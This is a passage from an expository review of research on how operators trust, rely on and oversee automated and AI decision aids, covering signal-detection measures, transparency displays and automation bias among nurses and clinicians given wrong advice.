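The ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because people judge their understanding with the same mental model that may be wrong. Suppose a nurse believes that no alert means no danger. If the tool is silent on 886 of 1,000 patient-nights and wrong on 4 of those, the belief will be correct on 99.5% of the silent nights. A year on the ward will probably make the nurse more confident, even though almost none of that experience involves cases where the belief is wrong.

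A self-rating is weaker evidence than even the one-off tests that Blaha and colleagues criticise, because people can rate themselves without answering any question correctly. It is more useful alongside a prediction test, where it can separate people who are confident and wrong from those who are wrong but unsure. A confident nurse who is wrong needs retraining more urgently, because an unsure one might well check the patient anyway.

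### Records of reliance

Researchers can also record whether operators accept advice, delegate a task, step in or check the system's work. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* recommends combining these records with questionnaires, because people's answers only partly match how much they actually rely on the system.

A high acceptance rate may include much agreement that has nothing to do with the AI. An operator who is right 85% of the time when working alone would agree with about 85% of correct advice without reading it. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance by asking for the operator's own answer first, then counting only the cases where the AI disagrees. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined such disagreements in ten datasets, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. People switched to the AI's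 answer in an estimated 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong. In ordinary work nobody records the operator's first answer, and asking for it may change how people treat the advice.

Researchers also need enough cases of wrong advice. If an AI is right 98% of the time, 100 decisions will include only about two errors, so they often stage errors, as in Joint Activity Testing, a method for testing people and machines together.

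### Sensitivity and bias

A single acceptance rate can't show whether operators accept the right advice. Researchers need two figures: *H*, the share of correct advice that operators accept (hits), and *F*, the share of wrong advice that they accept (false alarms). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, combines these into a sensitivity *d*′ and a bias *c*:

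*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is how well operators can tell correct advice from wrong advice. The theory assumes that advice seems sound to operators to varying degrees, and that correct advice seems sounder on average. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *d*′ as the distance between two such averages, in standard deviations. When *d*′ is 0, operators can't tell the difference. Bias is their tendency to accept advice (negative values) or reject it (positive values), whatever its quality.

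Suppose operators accept 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. Their sensitivity is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. If a new display raises acceptance of correct advice to 95% and leaves acceptance of wrong advice at 60%, sensitivity rises to 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. The display helps, because operators now reject correct advice half as often. But they still accept wrong advice just as often, so the display has not made the work safer if the main danger is following wrong advice.

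| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity *d*′ | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| New display | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| A different new display | 90% | 46% | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| Old display, more sceptical operators | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Operators have almost the same sensitivity with the two new displays, but only with the second do they reject any more of the wrong advice. The sceptical operators reject the most wrong advice, although they are hardly better at recognising it. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong advice alongside *d*′ and *c*.

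The best bias depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. With the old display, operators reject 90 pieces of correct advice and accept 60 pieces of wrong advice, while the sceptical operators reject 270 and accept 30. The sceptics do worse if accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting correct advice (390 units of harm against 330), but better if it does nine times as much (540 against 630). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a standard for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes. That paper counts a caught error as the hit, which leaves *d*′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so interpreting *c* requires knowing which definition a study uses.

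In Berger and colleagues' study, people accepted an average of 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of +0.63, meaning that people could barely tell good advice from bad and tended to reject both. These figures cover only disagreements, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

The estimates are unstable when there are few errors. If an operator accepts none of five pieces of wrong advice, *F* is 0 and the formula gives an infinite result. The usual correction adds one half to the number accepted and one to the total, so *F* becomes 0.5 ÷ 6 = 8%. If the operator accepts one of the five, *F* is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 25%. That one decision lowers *d*′ by about 0.7, twice as much as the new display raised it. Five staged errors are far too few to assess one nurse, though they may be enough to compare large groups.

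### What the field has measured

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, by Kargarnovin and colleagues, classified 104 experiments and other studies with human participants, published between 2015 and 2025, by their main subject:

| Main subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Performance | 24 |
| Trust | 15 |
| Explainability and transparency | 13 |
| Decision-making | 11 |
| Team processes | 10 |
| Perception of the AI | 10 |
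| Communication | 8 |
| Autonomy | 8 |
| Ethics | 5 |

Shared mental models have no category of their own and appear only as one possible indicator of team processes. The emphasis on performance is understandable because employers care about it, but a good result doesn't show whether operators understood the system or were lucky in the cases they got. The categories are also so broad that a study could count as measuring trust if it recorded only reliance, and performance if it recorded only how effective people thought the team was.

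The reviewers did not formally appraise the quality of the studies because they considered the methods too varied for a single scoring tool. That is reasonable, but they had said they chose a systematic review over a looser scoping review partly to evaluate quality. Readers can use their counts to see what researchers have studied, but not to judge how reliable the results are.

Methods for studying mental models also vary. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) called for a methodology for eliciting and analysing users' mental models of AI. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies that had tried to elicit such models and found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one particular system, while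 others looked for popular beliefs about a whole class of systems, so two studies of "mental models of AI" may have measured different things.

Long-term and workplace studies are scarce. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for more of both but don't count how many exist. About a third of the studies they review concern aviation, defence, emergency response or healthcare, but these labels describe the subject of the task, so a study of students flying a simulated drone can count as defence. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams found that most took place in laboratories. In a laboratory session, researchers can stage a failure and measure how trust changes, but they can't observe how a nurse's trust changes over the dozens of shifts between one patient the system misses and the next.

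## Does showing more of an automated system's reasoning help operators?

In most experiments, people judged a system's advice more accurately when the screen showed the reasons behind it. The improvements were usually moderate, and in several experiments people accepted more correct advice but followed wrong advice as often as before. There is less evidence about automation that acts without asking, and some of the more detailed displays made performance worse.

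### Choosing between two plans

Much of the research uses simulated uncrewed vehicles and displays based on the SAT model, which separates what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In the best-known experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students supervised a mixed group of vehicles. For each mission, an AI agent suggested two plans and recommended Plan A, sometimes wrongly. The students had to choose a plan by weighing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against what the commander wanted.

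The students saw one of three screens. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as how fast each vehicle was and how the environment would affect it. The third also listed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would change a vehicle's speed. The middle columns of this table show the results, as given in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The last two columns apply those rates to 1,000 recommendations, assuming that 800 are right.

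| What the screen showed | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong advice followed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 192 | 90 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 104 | 66 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 88 | 38 |

Information about uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted correct advice, but it made them reject wrong advice more often, by 14 percentage points. Bhaskara suggests that this information encouraged people to question the agent. The students did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload with the fuller screens. They trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest screen than with the simplest, and in this case the higher trust accompanied better decisions.

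*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a replication that again used a base defence task, but with a redesigned screen. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, by the developers of the SAT model, reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise. But this time people took significantly longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

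### Why people may accept more correct advice but still follow wrong advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger and more detailed experiment. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. After each mission, the students learned whether it had been right.

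For half of the missions, the screen showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each factor, and bar graphs of how it had calculated the scores. The table gives the effect of this fuller display. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in the results a change accounts for, after excluding variation explained by the experiment's other variables. By convention, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large.

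| Outcome | With the fuller display | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | More | .34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant change | – |
| Sensitivity (telling correct advice from wrong) | Better | .16 |
| Bias towards accepting advice | Stronger | .18 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | Shorter | .09 |
| Perceived workload | Lower | .07 |
| Trust | Higher | .05 |
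| Perceived usability | Higher | .05 |

This is a good result by most standards, since fuller displays rarely improve accuracy while also saving time and effort. But the whole gain in accuracy came from operators accepting more correct advice. The fuller display did not help them catch the system's mistakes, which may be an operator's main job.

The way the Recommender failed may explain this. When it was wrong, it had overlooked something, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or had miscalculated the effect. The fuller display reproduced the mistake because its bar graphs came from the same faulty calculation as the advice, so the graphs would often have appeared to support the advice. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the symbol for rain was missing from the graph, and a student could notice this only by comparing the graph with the map.

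In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a student who read it carefully could see that the recommendation did not fit. That accuracy, together with the information about uncertainty, may well be why people in that experiment rejected more wrong advice. Real systems will often behave more like the Recommender. On the hypothetical ward, an early-warning tool that gives a low score because it is using midnight readings might display "breathing rate normal" as a reason. That reason would accurately reflect the calculation but be as out of date as the score.

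Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two of their group's earlier experiments, in which a fuller display helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. In a 2021 experiment led by Adella Bhaskara, who also wrote the Australian review, the fuller display made people worse at telling the two apart. They became more inclined to accept advice and rejected less of the wrong advice.

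People may examine an automated system's reasoning only when they expect a mistake. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which also used uncrewed vehicles, the researchers told participants before each block of missions how reliable the automation would be. The fuller display helped people reject wrong advice only when reliability was low. The researchers suspected that people using the more reliable automation did not look closely enough at the extra information. This is discouraging for high-stakes work, because an organisation would normally choose a reliable system, and its operators would then have little reason to study the display when the system failed.

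### Statements of confidence

Designers could try to solve this problem by having the system show when its advice deserves a closer look. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. For 67 of the students, a label on each recommendation showed whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 students saw no labels.

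In principle, the labels could help operators choose which recommendations to check. High and lower confidence labels appeared equally often, so in 200 missions there would be 10 wrong recommendations among the 100 with high confidence and 40 among the 100 with lower confidence. If an operator had time to check only half of the missions but found every mistake in those, checking a random half would leave about 25 mistakes, while checking the missions with lower confidence would leave 10.

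Students who saw the labels did no better on any measure than those who didn't. They did pay attention to the labels. When the labels showed lower confidence, students took longer, reported more workload and became much less inclined to accept the advice (partial eta squared .47 for the change in bias). As a result, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and their ability to tell the two apart did not improve significantly. The labels also didn't work any better when combined with the fuller display, which they should have if they had prompted students to examine the reasons more carefully.

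One possible explanation is that the students had no other task and could check every mission. In two earlier studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and a colleague, alarms with several levels of urgency improved performance over alarms that were only on or off. The people in those studies had another task, and had more use for a signal about where to direct their attention. But Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from any of several formats, including percentages and odds, when people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots.

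The accuracy of the advice at each level of confidence also matters. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw its current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some in the first group said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was sensible because that advice was wrong 75% of the time. A student who did the same with the Recommender would have been wrong on 60% of the missions with lower confidence.

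So a hospital that buys an AI with a confidence display should find out what each level means in practice and tell staff how to respond to it. "Low confidence" could reasonably mean "do the opposite" for one system and "probably right, but check" for another.

### Does a fuller display improve situation awareness?

An operator who makes better decisions may not understand the situation any better. To test understanding directly, researchers have questioned people while they monitor a simulated version of the infantry squad's robotic mule.

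In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw the hazards and advantages of the surrounding terrain, and the third also saw projections and uncertainty. On four questions that every group had the information to answer, such as which of the robot's resources were currently in good condition, the groups scored almost the same (78%, 78% and 76%).

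The abstract of this US Army report states that the questions showed no significant differences. In the main text, the result for the four questions taken together was significant (*p* = .014), but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was. Because the averages were so similar, the safest reading is that the fuller displays did not help. Workload did not differ significantly either.

In the same experiment, Boyce and colleagues asked why the robot's resources had fallen. The group with the simplest display scored 31%, and the other two scored 86% and 79%. The simplest display did not contain the answer, so the researchers rightly left this question out of their comparison of all three groups. Including such a question could easily give a study an impressive result, but the difference would show that people can read a screen, not that they understand the wider situation any better.

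Selkowitz and colleagues had better results in a later experiment with the same robot. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people understood the robot's reasons better and predicted its future state better when the display included projections as well as reasons. The better predictions are partly to be expected, since the display contained predictions. The better understanding of the robot's reasons is more interesting because both displays showed those reasons. The effects were modest, with an eta squared (a similar measure to the one above) of about .06 to .07. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, unlike in the study of the two plans.

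### Ship navigators

A ship's officer has years of experience and may need quite different information from a student who has learned an experimental task in an hour or less. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Such a system might one day steer a ship while a person supervises it and judges whether its planned manoeuvres are safe.

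The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes the longer project that produced the display. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when avoiding other ships. They then designed layers of information that showed the system's reasoning, and refined them in workshops with five navigators. In the experiment, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The thesis presents this as evidence that transparency is an important condition for safe supervision.

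The result is encouraging because the researchers tested professionals and based the display on the work those professionals do. But interpreting a display is easier than supervising a real ship through a long, uneventful night. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the navigator study when they advise using transparency carefully where decisions are urgent.

### Nuclear power plant crews

In the most realistic tests, licensed crews operated a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three such experiments.

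Two of the experiments concerned automation that controls individual pieces of equipment, including controllers, automatic protections and limits, and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Such automation can be hard to notice. For example, a crew might try to start a pump without knowing that an interlock has blocked it. The crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible.

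In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures by itself, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that findings about equipment-level automation apply to automation that works more like an independent agent. Most of the AI systems now entering high-stakes work are closer to independent agents.

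Several differences between the experiments could explain this. A crew that watches software carry out a procedure has a different job from a crew that carries it out with the help of automatic protections. Tatasciore and colleagues note that a change of this kind can alter operators' roles, the division of tasks and teamwork, with unexpected effects on performance. The crews also had to look at a dedicated display to follow the procedure automation. Following a separate account of a procedure takes attention throughout, even when nothing is wrong, whereas a "blocked by interlock" mark beside a pump appears where the operator is already looking and explains one puzzling event. We cannot tell from the three experiments which of these differences mattered.

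### The case for keeping automation out of sight

In fields such as computer networking, technology is called "transparent" when people do not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish this "seeing-through" transparency from the "seeing-into" kind that human factors researchers recommend. They suggest calling the second kind "apparency" to avoid confusion.

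Designers can reasonably argue for hiding automation that is fail-safe and never needs the operator to do anything, because a display about it would only take attention away from other work. But it is hard to know that automation will never need the operator. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the developers of the Boeing 737 MAX and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant MCAS to be invisible to pilots. MCAS was far from fail-safe because it relied on a single sensor.

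### When the extra information has a cost

Operators need time and attention to read a display, and in some experiments adding information slowed them down or worsened their results. In a study by Helldin and colleagues, people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Showing them the accuracy of the sensors and the classifier's uncertainty improved both trust and performance, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. In another experiment, which Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot along a route. They used less fuel when the display showed the agent's reasoning, but they lost part of that saving when it also showed the predicted consequences of each route.

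Ambiguous information can also be harmful. In the convoy experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), adding the age of a fog report removed the benefit of giving a reason. Participants made the best decisions when they saw the reason alone, but they reported less trust then than when they saw no reason or a reason and its age.

In a second convoy experiment, participants had information about both possible routes. This time, the agent's reasons appeared to help nobody much and to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. This fits the idea that an explanation is most useful when it contains information the operator could not otherwise get. When people can already see both routes, the agent's reasons may mainly give them an excuse to stop comparing.

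Drivers may also do best with a moderate amount of information. *When more is less* tested 48 people in a car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. A voice or visual agent gave them a low, medium or high amount of information. People who received the medium amount had higher trust, lower workload and better situation awareness, at least in some conditions.

### A flight simulation with conflicting results

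*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, makes the strongest recent claim against transparency. Twenty-four qualified Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, took part in a simplified desktop simulation. They had to do four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, keep a moving circle on a target, manage fuel and answer radio calls. When the simulation estimated that a pilot's workload was too high, automation could take over one of these tasks.

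Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions. In two, an extra panel showed the estimated workload, the thresholds at which the automation would step in, and settings for changing how it made decisions. In the other two, the pilots saw only the automation's on/off switches. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested a handover or imposed it.

According to the report's summary, the extra panel increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring, and pilots without the panel were better at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend simple displays by default, with more information only at certain times or on request. But several averages in the same report point the other way:

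| Measure | Without the extra panel | With the extra panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Self-rated workload after each session, out of 100 | 61 | 61 |
| Score on questions about understanding | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Score on questions about what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The first two rows come from scores that the researchers reversed so that higher numbers would mean more workload. If the report describes this scoring correctly, the pilots multitasked and monitored better with the panel. They also scored far higher on the questions about what would happen next, but that may not mean much for flying, since one of these questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating.

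The report's averages support its claim about understanding. Most of the loss of understanding occurred when the automation took over tasks without asking, where the score fell from 0.70 to 0.57. When the pilots could accept or refuse each handover, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. Perhaps deciding kept the pilots aware of who was doing what. The benefit of voluntary handovers is therefore more convincing than the general recommendation to hide the system's reasoning. The panel explained how the automation estimated workload, but it did not help the pilots judge whether a particular piece of advice was correct, which was the purpose of the displays in the studies of uncrewed vehicles.

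### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of the research have been fairly positive overall. The navigator thesis includes a systematic review of 17 articles, and Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis in 2023. Tatasciore and colleagues cite both, along with a 2020 review led by Bhaskara, as showing that more transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slowing operators down or raising their workload. The pattern is clearer when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise its actions than when they only monitor it.

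Skraaning and colleagues are much more sceptical about the SAT model in particular, and consider it premature to call it validated. Their main objection is that researchers have used the same name for displays that show different things, sometimes within one laboratory. A "high transparency" display might add the expected outcome of a plan in one experiment, the agent's uncertainty in another, and the age of a report in a third. If one of these displays helps and another doesn't, it is hard to say what that means for the model.

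They also find the results uneven. At each level of the model, performance sometimes improved and sometimes did not, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. In a 2020 experiment by Guznov and colleagues, people supervised a robot following a path, and transparency had no effect on their situation awareness. These criticisms are fair, but they are stronger objections to the model as a theory than to the practice of giving operators reasons. An engineer deciding whether to show the uncertainty of a route can use the experiment on uncertainty without settling whether all three levels belong together.

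### Why the experiments disagree

Whether showing more reasoning helps seems to depend a good deal on the operator's task. In the studies with the clearest gains, people accepted or rejected one proposal at a time, and the display showed the facts relevant to that choice. Operators who supervise continuous automation must first decide when to look at the display, so even the right explanation can have no effect if they don't read it when it matters.

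Operators' expertise does not fully explain whether transparency helps them. Transparency helped the navigators, and it helped the nuclear crews with one kind of automation but not another. More information on the screen made no significant difference for the experienced air traffic controllers in the MAHALO simulations. None of these studies gave students and professionals the same task, so we cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of the task. A display may make up for some of the knowledge students have not yet acquired, while experts may mainly need to know what the automation has done or is about to do.

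The evidence on time pressure is also incomplete. Tatasciore and colleagues report that fuller displays improved accuracy in their group's earlier experiments on competing tasks and on time pressure, so being busy does not always cancel the benefit. The developers of the SAT model suggested that in an emergency an operator might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons, but nobody had tested this as of Bhaskara's review. Such a display could work for a pilot who already understands the system well, but without the reasons, the pilot would have no way to notice that the system had overlooked something.

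The content of the display probably matters most. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect than those telling people what to do. A description gives operators something to compare with what they can see for themselves.

The experiments have not tested whether transparent displays give operators a more accurate mental model. Designers expect them to, and expect the better model to lead to appropriate trust and better decisions. Bhaskara points out that none of the five studies in the 2017 review measured whether people's mental models had improved. People may have just read each answer off the screen. Researchers could check by letting operators use a fuller display for several weeks, then taking it away and asking them to predict when the system will be wrong. Operators who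 had learned the error boundary would do better than people who had never seen the display, but those who had only relied on the display would not.

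## What happens when skilled staff receive wrong AI advice?

Skilled staff often do worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice, even when the information in front of them doesn't support the advice. Experiments have shown this in both nurses and doctors, and explanations did little to prevent it. Requiring people to judge a case before they see the advice reduces overreliance, but people dislike this requirement, and it can make them reject correct advice.

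### Nurses with an early-warning tool

Three researchers at Ohio State University tested a tool much like the one on the hypothetical ward and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. Every case came with a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions: the chart alone, the chart with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, the chart with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the chart with both.

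Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages are easiest to understand as changes in how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. They can't be changes in the share of correct answers, which can't fall by more than 100%. Suppose that nurses without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% decline would reverse it, so other patients would get slightly higher ratings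 than emergencies. If the percentages instead describe how far the ratings were from the ideal, a 100% decline means that nurses were twice as far off. The first reading fits better because, when the predictions were misleading, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, in cases that nurses without AI had handled easily.

The figures are for the two extremes, so they don't measure how often a tool like this would mislead nurses on a real ward. The participants also worked remotely and could not see patients at the bedside, which is the best check a nurse has. However, a nurse on a ward may not go to the bedside either after seeing a low score.

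Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show what experienced staff would do. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Experience mattered more in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels read roughly 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 45%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists lost nearly half of their accuracy.

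### Why the annotations did not help

Adding annotations to the AI's predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that this surprised the researchers. In principle, nurses could have used the annotations to catch a bad prediction, such as when the AI predicted an emergency but the highlighted data looked harmless. But the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it "swept everything else away".

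One likely reason is that a prediction gives a conclusion, while highlighted data still need interpreting. To check the prediction against the highlights, a nurse has to assess the patient from scratch, which the prediction seemed to make unnecessary. Annotations can also reproduce the system's mistake, as the Recommender's bar graphs did in the vehicle experiment. An algorithm that has missed a slow rise in heart rate won't highlight the heart rate. This may be why annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, helping less than predictions when the AI was right and doing less harm when it was wrong. A hospital that worries most about missed emergencies might reasonably prefer a tool that only annotates.

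Morey and colleagues found that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how nurses think about a patient, and that the nurses were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The change in thinking is well supported, but ratings make it harder to rule out laziness or deliberate deference. A nurse who skims the chart after seeing a low score may give the same rating as one who reads it all but interprets it in light of the score. The first nurse needs a reason to read the chart, while the second needs to read it before seeing the score.

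### Doctors and a biased diagnostic model

An earlier experiment with practising clinicians had a similar result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably good model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

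Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Good model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, nearly four times the gain from the good model. Explanations reduced the loss by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. To recognise the bias from a marked X-ray, clinicians also need some idea of how image classifiers go wrong, which most never learn.

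### What an average score hides

A hospital that looked only at average performance might miss these losses. The midpoints of the ranges in the nurse study are a 60% gain from good predictions and a 108% loss from misleading ones. At those values, if one prediction in ten were misleading and the rest were good, average performance would still be 43% better than without AI (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). The average would fall below that of nurses working alone only if more than about 36% of predictions were misleading.

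Gains and losses from AI help can also cancel out. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes*, describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers about facts, bias and unsafe actions. Their verdicts were right 62.5% of the time when they worked alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. But people working alone caught 36.7% of the AI's mistakes, while people with assistance caught only 20.6%.

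*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) notes that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that developers generally don't test whether the person can do so. Developers also often ignore the opposite risk, that the person will overrule the machine when it is right.

Morey, Rayo and their laboratory began developing Joint Activity Testing in 2020 to fill this gap. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as a way to measure how people and a machine perform together as the work becomes more challenging. In outline, a tester:

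1. chooses a measure of joint performance and a measure of how challenging each case is;
2. collects cases from the real work, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails;
3. has the people who do this work go through the cases with and without the AI, using each version of the design under consideration;
4. plots the joint performance against the level of challenge;
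5. looks for a point where performance collapses, and uses the shape of the curve to estimate what would happen in harder cases than the ones tested.

The most important result in the nurse study is how performance changed as the AI's predictions went from accurate to misleading. A tool that nurses perform slightly worse with when its predictions are accurate could be the safer choice if their performance declines gradually as the predictions become misleading.

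The fifth step is the most ambitious and the least secure. Ten cases give only a few points on a curve, which may decline gently through those cases and still drop sharply beyond them. The method's developers acknowledge that it is also slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm. They warn that fixing only the failures a test reveals will leave others in place, and they would prefer designers to help operators recognise and recover from failures in general.

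### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two did alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair did better than the person alone. When the AI alone outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence did not reliably change these results.

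Judging a human-AI team against whichever partner does better alone sets a demanding standard, and it isn't always the right one. Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* points out that the combinations in the analysis usually beat people working alone. If the law or hospital policy requires a nurse to decide, the practical choice is between a nurse with the tool and a nurse without it.

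A more specific objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 publications behind the analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten of the 74. The paper then compared results by whether people received this feedback and whether the AI gave explanations. Positive figures, again in standard deviations, mean that the combination did better than the better partner alone.

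| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Experiments with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Of these four figures, only −0.31 is clearly different from zero. So explanations without feedback were associated with worse results, and explanations with feedback may have been associated with better ones. This makes sense if people need feedback on which explanations came with wrong answers before they can use explanations to spot errors.

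The evidence is limited, however. The +0.30 comes from 24 results, and no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also point out that feedback teaches people less when it is late or unreliable. Feedback on a ward is often both. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, nobody may know whether the alert was right.

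### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

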